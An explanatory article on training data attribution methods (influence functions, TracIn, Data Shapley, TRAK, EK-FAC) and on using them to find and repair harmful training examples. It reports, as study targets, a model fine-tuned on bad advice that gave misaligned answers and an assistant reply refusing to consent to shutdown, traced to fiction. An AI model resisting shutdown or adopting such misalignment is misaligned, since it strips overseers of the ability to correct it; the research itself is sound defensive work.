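# Finding and repairing harmful training data by tracing model errors to individual examples

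## What is a harmful training example, and how does the repair loop work?

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output or behaviour of a model. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s studied how far a single unusual data point could shift a fitted line. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique to modern machine learning. Ma (2025), in *Data Attribution*, says attribution can be used to explain individual predictions, detect unsafe training data and work out compensation for copyright holders. Developers also use it to repair models. When a model makes a mistake, they look for the training examples that contributed to it, fix or delete them, and train the model again.

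### The vocabulary of training

A spam filter makes a convenient case. Koh and Liang trained one on 4,147 emails and kept another 1,035 for testing. Each email is a training example: an input (the text) together with a label, the answer that the model ought to give ("spam" or "not spam"). The model turns the input into a prediction by means of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how far the prediction lies from the label, so a confident wrong answer has a high loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves the parameters the other way:

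new θ = θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, z for the training example, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and training passes over the dataset many times, so each example contributes to a series of small parameter updates. Attribution is an attempt to work out afterwards what effect those contributions had.

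Wrong labels can make a model less accurate on new examples even when it fits its training examples almost perfectly. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their classifier reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images, wrong labels included. On new images its accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on clean labels. Because training accuracy can hide this kind of damage, developers keep some data out of training. They use a validation set during development to choose settings and find mistakes worth tracing, and they save a test set for measuring the finished model. Evaluating a repair on the same mistakes that guided it would make the repair look more effective than it is.

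Large language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence for a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. In pretraining, the model works through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and the "label" at each point is the next token. A shorter midtraining stage concentrates on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts and answers. Next, preference training uses prompts with an accepted and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the accepted kind relative to the rejected kind, for instance by direct preference optimisation (DPO). People can produce this data by choosing between two responses to the same prompt (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), though language models can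 also do the choosing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check, usually comes last.

Retraining means running all or part of this process again on changed data. The most direct way to measure what one example did is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and seeing what changed. Doing this for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples. That is feasible for a small spam filter. But the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Attribution methods exist because nobody can repeat that for each document. The stages after pretraining and midtraining took only about nine of the 56 days, which is probably one reason repair experiments on language models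 tend to edit fine-tuning or preference data.

### Harmful to what?

A harmful training example is one whose removal or correction would improve the model on a stated target. The target might be a single prediction, accuracy over a validation set, or how often a chatbot shows some behaviour. It has to be stated because the same example can help with one prediction and hurt another. Koh and Liang found a picture of a handwritten 7, labelled as a 7, that made their model less likely to recognise a different 7. In another experiment, they found that some photographs of dogs helped a model identify a fish.

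Harmful examples get into datasets by several routes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, mention measurement error, labelling mistakes by people and by algorithms, unrepresentative samples and deliberate sabotage. The repair literature deals mostly with five kinds:

- A wrong label. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled a fifth of the handwritten 9s in a dataset as 4s.
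- An outlier. In an example from Hammoudeh and Lowd, the data follow the line y = 2x except for one point at x = 5, y = 1.2, and that point alone tilts the fitted line until it predicts every training value poorly.
- Data from the wrong population. Koh and Liang trained a model of hospital readmission on data in which three of the only four young children had been readmitted, and it misjudged many of the children in the test set.
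- A pattern that misleads the model about a subgroup. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a model for predicting reoffending that wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at twice the rate of white defendants.
- An answer that teaches unwanted behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

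Wrong labels, or label noise, can fall at random across a dataset or follow a pattern, as when annotators make more mistakes about one group of patients than about the rest. Patterned noise overlaps with the subgroup problem, since the model learns the annotators' error as if it were a fact about the group. Preference data can also be mislabeled. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a DPO dataset in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The suspicious pairs were ones whose accepted answer complied with a harmful request and whose rejected answer refused.

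Training examples can be harmful even when they are accurate, as every record in the hospital case was. Koh and Liang created the fault by removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. None of those 20 had been readmitted. Deleting the three readmitted children would discard true records, so the better repair is to find the missing ones.

### Which way the scores point

An attribution method gives each training example an influence score for a particular target. The sign of that score causes a good deal of confusion, so it helps to tie it to leave-one-out retraining:

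influence of z on target t = (loss on t after training without z) − (loss on t after training with z)

A positive score means that training on the example lowered the loss on the target output, making the model more likely to produce it. A negative score means the opposite. Whether the example's effect is harmful depends on whether the target is an output the model should produce.

| Target output | What a positive score means | Where to look for harmful examples |
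|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a trusted held-out set (validation influence) | The example helps the model to get them right | Most negative scores |
| An unwanted answer or behaviour | The example promotes it | Most positive scores |
| The example's own label (self-influence) | The example helps the model to fit that label | Most positive scores, where wrong labels mix with rare but correct cases |

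In the hospital case, the target was the correct answer for a child the model had misclassified. The one training child who had not been readmitted got a strongly positive score, and the three who had got strongly negative scores. All four were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

Papers differ in which sign they give to harmful examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd give positive scores to examples that improve the model's performance, as in the first row of the table. Jørgensen and colleagues do the reverse, so wrong labels appear as tall positive bars in their charts, and their scores need a change of sign before they can be compared with the rest. Some methods don't use the loss and instead score examples with a probe (a direction in the model's internal activations that marks a behaviour) or an LLM judge (a language model that reads each example and rates it). These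 methods give higher scores to examples that seem more likely to promote the behaviour. "Top-ranked" examples are those at the harmful end of the list, whether their scores are positive or negative.

### The loop, step by step

Repair by attribution follows much the same steps for a spam filter as for a chatbot. Rosser and Lee give a recent language-model example in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours from it.

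1. Collect correct and incorrect predictions. For a classifier this means running the validation set and noting the errors. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions for each behaviour, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, and had another language model grade the answers.
2. Score every training example against the chosen target.
3. Inspect the top of the list. A reader checks whether the examples are faulty and whether the faults share a cause, such as one careless annotator or one bad source.
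4. Intervene, by deleting the examples, correcting their labels or rewriting them. Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% and, in a second pass, the top 25%.
5. Retrain from the same starting point with the same settings.
6. Compare the new model with two others, one trained on the unmodified dataset and one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

The comparison with the unmodified dataset shows whether the model got better, but not whether the scores were the reason, because deleting data changes a model however the data is chosen. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that ranked highest under EK-FAC, an approximate way of computing influence scores, lowered the rate to 12.15%. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered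 it to 13.94%. The random deletion removed almost equal numbers of risky and ordinary examples, so it reduced the amount of training but left the mixture about the same. The ranking therefore accounts for less than 2 points of the 6.6-point drop.

A baseline is also needed because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data give slightly different models, since the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary. *f-INE* (2025) defines a set of examples as influential only if deleting it shifts the result by more than the randomness of training would. Testing this takes more than one retrained model, and Paulo and colleagues trained 12 for each deletion they tested.

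Comparing a repair with random deletion tests whether choosing examples by score works better than chance, but only comparing it with training on the full dataset tests whether deletion improved the model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), deleting the worst-scoring 10% of a preference dataset gave better accuracy than deleting examples chosen at random or by the other methods tested, but the gain over training on the full dataset was not statistically significant.

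### Data-centric AI

The loop is one tool in data-centric AI, the wider practice of improving a system mainly by improving its data while the model code stays fixed. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab, popularised the term in 2021. In MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, he defined it as the discipline of systematically engineering the data that a successful system needs. In the opposite approach, model-centric AI, practitioners take the dataset as given and work on architectures and training techniques. Machine learning courses and benchmark competitions teach this approach because they give everyone the same data.

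The idea became popular through Ng's letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, which argued that for many practical applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, teams progress faster by improving the data than by improving the code. His best-known illustration was a steel-inspection system. *The Data-Centric AI Paradigm* reports that cleaning the labels improved the system, but changing its architecture barely did.

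Tracing errors to individual examples is only one part of data-centric AI, which also includes reconciling the answers of several annotators, creating extra examples and choosing which data to label next. Some people in the field combine work on the data with work on the model. MIT CSAIL's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, the opening lecture of a course on the subject, recommends training a baseline model, using it to improve the dataset, and only then trying other models, repeating the last two steps as needed.

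### Three questions that look like one

Attribution can "work" in three senses. The score can be accurate, meaning that retraining without the example would change the target by about the predicted amount. The flagged example can be bad, meaning that a competent reader would call it wrong. Or fixing the example can improve the model. Koh and Liang measured each separately. They compared predicted with actual changes in loss after deleting single images of digits. They also flipped 10% of the labels in their spam dataset, counted how many of the flipped labels a checker would find while working down the ranking, and tracked accuracy on test emails as the checker corrected the labels.

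The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Suppose a wrongly labelled email appears twice in a dataset. Deleting either copy may change nothing, because the other remains. A score near zero would then be accurate, even though the example is bad. Garima and colleagues raise this problem about any method that imitates leave-one-out retraining. Conversely, the handwritten 7 was a sound example that hurt the model's prediction on another 7.

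The clearest measurements come from Paulo and colleagues, who trained a model entirely on bad career advice. It gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Deleting the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, even though those examples were also bad advice. The researchers also ranked the data with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, but deleting the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

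They then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, which ought to favour the classifier. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the EK-FAC influence scores. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one.) Paulo and colleagues still found the influence scores better for choosing which examples to delete.

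## How is one example's contribution to a prediction calculated?

Measuring contributions by leave-one-out retraining would take 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10, each leaving out one training image. The influence function uses the trained model to estimate, without retraining, how the parameters would change if one example were removed and how much that change would affect the loss on the target.

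### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n examples. If one example z is given a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead, where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z. Koh and Liang give the standard derivation, which follows.

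1. At a minimum the gradient is zero. For the original model, ∇R(θ̂) = 0. The reweighted model has slightly different parameters, θ̂ + Δ, and for it ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
2. If Δ is small, the gradient at the new parameters is roughly the old gradient plus the curvature times the distance moved: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ = HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slope in each direction changes as each parameter moves.
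3. Putting this into the second equation, and ignoring the tiny term that multiplies ε by Δ, leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0. So Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). With ε = −1/n, the parameters move by Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. A small movement of the parameters changes the test loss by about the test gradient times that movement.

The result is the influence function:

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

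Both gradients are computed on the trained model. As before, a positive score means z helps. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the formula because they describe adding weight to z instead of removing it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) does this, so a positive score in that review means z is harmful.

The gradient at z describes how this example pulls on the parameters. If the model already fits z almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and removing z will change very little. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a change in the parameters. This change is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The test gradient then shows whether a change in that direction affects the prediction in question, and 1/n accounts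 for z being only one of n training examples.

Koh and Liang tested whether these factors were necessary by leaving them out for a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they dropped the part of the gradient that reflects how badly the model fits a training image, they overestimated the influence of many images. When they dropped the inverse Hessian, which accounts for curvature, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a 7 and every training 1 appeared to hurt, so they would have missed the harmful 7 described earlier.

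### Four numbers, worked in full

Suppose the model is one number, θ, and the loss on an example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the 10 is a typing error for 4. The best fit is the mean, θ = 4. The test value is 2.5, so the test loss is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125.

The gradient of the loss on each example is θ − z, which gives 3, 2, 1 and −6. The test gradient is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H and its inverse are both 1.

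Removing the 10 should therefore move the fit by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Multiplying by the test gradient gives the estimated change in test loss, 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25. Retraining here only means taking the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The fit actually moves to 2, a change of −2, and the test loss falls from 1.125 to 0.125, a change of −1.0.

| Example removed | Gradient | Estimated move of the fit | True move | Estimated change in test loss | True change |
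|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.125 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.75 | +1.22 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.375 | +0.56 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −2.25 | −1.00 |

The signs and ranking are correct, but the sizes are quite inaccurate because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples when only three would remain. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ corrects for that and gives exactly −2. With 50,000 examples instead of four, the same correction would be negligible.

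The other error comes from treating the test loss as a straight line. A loss of 1.125 can't fall by 2.25, because it can't go below zero. The slope is 1.5 only near θ = 4. It shrinks as θ falls, reaches zero at 2.5 and then turns negative. The slope gets steeper as θ rises, so the formula understates how much removing the 1 raises the loss. Deep networks add other errors, which the next section covers.

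Correcting the 10 to 4 would be a better repair here than deleting the example, because it would bring the fit to exactly 2.5 and the test loss to zero.

### Self-influence and validation influence

Nothing in the formula requires the test example to be a new one. If z takes both places, the result is self-influence, the estimated rise in an example's own loss if training had left it out:

self-influence of z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

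For the four numbers, this is proportional to the squared gradients, which are 9, 4, 1 and 36. The wrong value, 10, scores four times as high as the next highest. The other three numbers would not lead a model to predict 10, so the fit gets as close to 10 as it does only because 10 is in the training data. Computing the scores requires no trusted data, and Koh and Liang used them to decide which emails a checker should look at first.

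But the squared gradient would still be 36 if the 10 were a correct measurement of something rare. Self-influence measures how much an example conflicts with the rest of the data, so someone still has to judge whether the example is wrong. The 1, for example, is correct but comes second on the list.

Validation influence replaces the single test example with a trusted held-out set. Because the formula multiplies by the test gradient, one can average the gradients over the held-out set and then do the rest of the calculation once. If the trusted values were 2 and 3, their gradients at θ = 4 would be 2 and 1, which average to 1.5, so the scores would be the same as in the table. The 10 gets −2.25, and the 1, which looked suspicious by self-influence, is the most helpful of the four examples.

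The drawback is that someone has to assemble a trusted held-out set that resembles the cases that matter. A training example of a rare disease can be credited with improving predictions about that disease only if the set includes some patients who have it.

### The trouble with curvature

In the four-number model, the Hessian is a single number. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. With n training examples, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations.

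Koh and Liang avoided this by never constructing the Hessian explicitly. Multiplying it by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a series of such multiplications can approximate H⁻¹ times the test gradient, a procedure called LiSSA. They did this once for each test example, then multiplied the result by every training gradient. On 55,000 images of digits, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate results. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, LiSSA usually takes hundreds to thousands of multiplications, and it has to start again for each new target.

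The derivation also assumes that the model is at the lowest point of its loss, but developers usually stop training neural networks before they reach it. In large networks, the loss is flat or even curves downwards in many directions, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The common remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping.

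With this change, the score approximates how the finished model would adjust to a different weight on z while penalties keep the model's parameters and outputs close to where they were. It no longer approximates the effect of retraining from scratch, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

### TracIn: adding up the steps of training

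TracIn, a method by Garima and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Each training step changes the parameters slightly, which raises or lowers the test loss. TracIn adds up these changes in loss over all the steps that used z. If each step uses a single example, the totals for all the examples add up exactly to the change in test loss over the whole training run.

Measuring this directly would mean choosing the test example before training began. So the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save along the way. A step of size η along the gradient of z lowers the test loss by roughly η times the product of the two gradients, which gives

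TracIn(z, test) = sum over checkpoints of η ∇L(z) · ∇L(test)

The score is positive if the two gradients mostly point the same way, so a step that improves the fit to z also improves the prediction on the test example. For a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between this step-by-step approximation and the actual changes in loss.

In the example with four numbers, this score can be far from the effect of removal. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and θ increases towards 4. At θ = 0, the gradient of the 10 is −10 and the test gradient is −2.5. Their product is +25, because the 10 pulls θ up towards the correct value of 2.5. At θ = 4, the gradients are −6 and 1.5, and the product is −9. The 10, which is a typing error, helps early in training and hurts later, so its total score depends on which checkpoints are included in the sum.

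The choice of checkpoints matters in real datasets too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the examples ranked highest at the 30th checkpoint included more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at the 150th included more mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues think this is because the model learns different classes at different times. On the digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients become very small once the loss levels off.

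TracIn requires saved checkpoints and one gradient per example at each checkpoint. It is better suited to showing how an example affected a past training run than to predicting the effect of deleting it. Researchers working on large models often use only the final checkpoint, which reduces the method to a dot product of two gradients.

### Data Shapley: averaging over many datasets

Leave-one-out scores depend heavily on what else is in the dataset, as with the wrongly labelled email that appeared twice. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) addresses this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

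Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S of the data. If the examples are added one at a time in a random order, the contribution of an example z is V(S ∪ {z}) − V(S), where S contains the examples added before z. The Data Shapley value of z is its average contribution over every possible order.

Suppose either copy of the email lowers accuracy by 2 points on its own, and adding the second does no further harm. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of −1 point. Leave-one-out retraining would give both a value of zero.

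Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from a choice of scale, data Shapley is the only rule that meets three conditions: an example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and an example's values for separate test cases add up to its value for all of them together.

The exact calculation is feasible only for tiny datasets, because each extra example doubles the number of subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples. For each order, they stop retraining once performance is close to that of the full dataset and count the remaining contributions as zero. This still takes a great many training runs, and several of their experiments used simple models, such as logistic regression on 1,000 patients.

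Shapley values suit decisions about the general worth of data, such as how much to pay for a record or whether to keep using a supplier. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres and found that the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age, which the researchers suggest explains the negative value. Shapley values are less suited to repairing one particular model, because they average an example's effect over many datasets, including a lot of small ones that nobody intends to train on. An example can have a low Shapley value even if deleting it from the full dataset makes no difference.

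### Datamodels and TRAK: learning from retrained models

Another approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) record each model's output for a chosen target, then fit a simple function that predicts this output from the list of examples in the subset. In the linear version, each training example has one coefficient, which serves as its influence score, and the prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' coefficients.

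Datamodels need no assumptions about gradients, curvature or whether training has finished, because their evidence comes from real training runs. They suit predictions about removing whole groups of examples, but they require an enormous amount of computation. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) say in *TRAK* that accurate coefficients may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, and they treat datamodels as a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

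TRAK is their own cheaper method. It works in five steps.

1. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained parameters. The network then behaves like logistic regression, a simple classifier with well-understood mathematics, and the gradient of each example takes the place of its input.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves the products between gradients, which are all that the calculation needs.
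3. Apply the known leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression. The curvature matrix is now small enough to invert.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset, and average the results. This smooths out differences that come from the randomness of training and deals better with duplicated examples.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few examples.

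The formula in the third step originally included a correction like the one that turned −1.5 into −2 in the example. Park and colleagues left it out after finding that it had little effect on real datasets.

On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. It still requires several trained models and, for each model, one gradient per example. This makes it practical for someone who can train a classifier ten times but not ten thousand. For a language model that costs millions of dollars to train, even ten runs are too many, but Park and colleagues found that checkpoints from a single run can replace the separate models.

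### EK-FAC and models of 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto then applied them to a model with 52 billion. They approximated the curvature matrix using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), so that inverting it took little computation.

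A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its share of the curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. But the gradient for any one weight is the product of the activation coming in and the gradient at the output. If those two quantities vary independently, two smaller matrices with 17 million entries in total are enough to describe the curvature. One records how the 1,000 inputs vary together, and the other records how the 4,000 output gradients vary together. Inverting each of them separately is then equivalent to inverting the full matrix.

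The two quantities are not independent, so EK-FAC adds a correction. It keeps the main directions of variation from the two tables but remeasures the size of the gradients along each one. Damping adds a constant to each measurement, and the method then divides by the sum. It also treats the layers as independent of each other.

Fitting the tables takes a lot of computation but is done only once per model. After that, each new target takes a few matrix multiplications, while LiSSA needs another long series of steps. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate and, when there were several targets to score, orders of magnitude faster.

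Computing a training gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would still take as much computation as pretraining itself, and a naive implementation would have to repeat the work for each target. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to run a keyword search and score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the target. The other was to keep compressed versions of hundreds of target gradients in memory, so that they could compare each training gradient with all of them after computing it once. With the second method, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, which was still a fraction of the data.

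Their results show that a keyword search can miss influential training sequences. One target was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence had few words in common with the reply. It was a science fiction passage in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

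Grosse and colleagues also reduced computation by scoring only the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests this shortcut on a very small language model. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds. On a large model, the faster scoring may be worth the lost accuracy.

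### Storing the gradients

EK-FAC still has to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of targets, which is awkward for debugging because one question tends to lead to another. Most of the faster methods from 2025 and 2026 compute each gradient once and store a compressed copy. Compression is essential because a single uncompressed gradient from a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes.

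LoGRA, an established method, shrinks each layer's gradient by random projection, much as TRAK does. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that a layer's projected gradient, which is a table of numbers, is close to the product of two short lists, so they store only the lists. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time to score 1,000 targets from 782 to 36 seconds, with slightly worse results. Shrinking the gradients less in the projection step gave clearly better results than LoGRA and still took less storage and time. They also ran the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

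Faster methods are still somewhat less accurate. On a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 targets. The most accurate version of LoRIF took under five minutes once its store of gradients was ready, but EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a simplified version of LoRIF to trace the loss of safe behaviour back to training data, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. It ranks documents by how closely their gradients align with those of a target set.

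Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress gradients even further. They use EK-FAC to choose the directions that matter most for influence, then refine the choice using the training gradients. They store only whether each gradient is positive or negative along each direction, and one overall size per component of the model. This shrinks a gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model from 62 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes.

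Processing one example takes about a quarter of a second on a single graphics processor. A million examples would take about three days and 116 gigabytes of storage, which a small research group could manage. On GPT-2, the method predicted retraining results better than rival compression methods that used 16 times the storage. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much computation, so Heo and colleagues could only check that the compressed scores ranked examples in much the same order as EK-FAC did. That check would not reveal any mistakes EK-FAC itself makes on those models.

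*Influcoder* (2026) describes a different shortcut, in which a small text encoder learns to match a larger model's influence rankings and then ranks new examples from their text. It processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable substitute. Because it learns from influence scores, it is likely to reproduce their errors and add some of its own.

### Scoring by activations

Activation-based scoring does without gradients. The model only has to read each training example once, which is cheaper than computing a gradient and needs far less memory. The general recipe is simple. Collect some answers that show the behaviour of interest and some similar answers that don't. Run both sets through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that marks the behaviour. The score of a training example with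 activations a(z) is its position along that direction:

score of z = a(z) · v / |v|

For preference data, one can score the accepted and rejected answers separately and subtract the rejected answer's score from the accepted answer's. A pair with a large positive difference rewards the model for moving towards the behaviour. Goodfire's probes, from the previous section, are a method of this kind.

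A high score shows that the model represents an example as similar to the behaviour. Unlike the other scores in this section, this one doesn't approximate any change in training, so it doesn't show whether training on the example would make the behaviour more common. If the model already predicts an example perfectly, the example's gradient is zero and it has no influence, however far along the direction it lies. An example can also promote a behaviour that it doesn't display, as the bad career advice did.

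The evidence on activations is mixed. Li and colleagues tested a related method that compares the activations of each training example with those of the target text. On the small GPT-2 model, it scored all 487 targets in 0.15 seconds, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.01 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC. That test matched one text with another, so it is weak evidence about directions built from many contrasting answers. *Influcoder* cites work from 2025 in which an activation-based method chose training data better than influence scores did at larger scales. It also reports that influence methods consistently beat the alternatives at filtering toxic text and tracing facts to their sources.

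Activation scores are therefore best suited to a first pass over a dataset that is too large to compute gradients for, when the behaviour is easy to demonstrate with contrasting answers. They are poorly suited to explaining a single wrong prediction, because building a direction requires a set of examples.

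## How closely do the scores match what retraining shows?

Influence functions predict the effect of deleting an example well for logistic regression, which has a single best fit, but often not for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trained several small networks on images of handwritten digits. For each network, they deleted 20 random training images one at a time, retrained, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists put items in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.01 for a simple network with two hidden layers and −0.06 for ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier.

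### Why the derivation strains

Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five causes.

1. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many solutions that fit the data equally well, and the starting parameters affect which one training reaches. The influence function describes small movements around the current solution, but retraining from scratch can arrive at a different one.
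2. Damping, the constant added to the curvature, acts as a penalty on moving the parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
3. Developers usually stop training early. In the example with four numbers (1, 2, 3 and 10), suppose training stops at θ = 3 on its way to 4. If someone then deletes the 1 and trains to the end, the fit moves to 5. But finishing the training on all four numbers would have moved it to 4 anyway, so the deletion accounts for only half of the change.
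4. The formula measures the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight and extends it in a straight line to full removal.
5. Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

In most of the networks, the straight-line estimate and the approximate inverse each contributed at most a tenth as much as the other causes to the gap between the scores and retraining. A more exact calculation would therefore do little to close that gap. In a small transformer language model, early stopping contributed the most. More damping makes the calculation more accurate but moves the scores further from what retraining would give.

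Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, attribute more of the error to the straight-line estimate. They studied networks that had converged on data with many wrong labels. Even a perfect estimate of how the parameters move can give the wrong change in validation loss if that loss curves sharply near the current solution. Their evidence is less direct, because they tested how well the scores identified wrong labels and did not compare the scores with retraining. The two findings may also apply to different situations, since Bae and colleagues did not set out to study noisy labels.

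### What influence functions approximate instead

Bae and colleagues showed that the scores are much closer to a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ̂) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θ̂|²

where θ̂ is the trained model, z is the example to remove and the sum runs over all n training examples.

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which equals the loss at the new prediction for example i, minus the loss at the old prediction, minus the change in loss given by the tangent line at the old prediction. For common losses, using this term is equivalent to replacing the training labels with the model's old predictions. The second term pushes up the loss on z, which undoes some of the model's fit to that example. The third term is the damping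 penalty, and λ sets its strength.

Since the model already matches its own predictions perfectly, θ̂ counts as fully trained even if training stopped early. With no damping, deleting the 1 gives a PBRF of 3.67 for the model that stopped at θ = 3, which no longer includes the movement that finishing the training would have caused. For the finished model at θ = 4, the PBRF is 5, the same as retraining.

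The rank correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF was 0.99 for the simple network and 0.76 for ResNet-20. The lowest correlation among the five networks was 0.52. These figures are rough because they rest on only 20 deletions per network, but every network's scores matched the PBRF better than they matched retraining.

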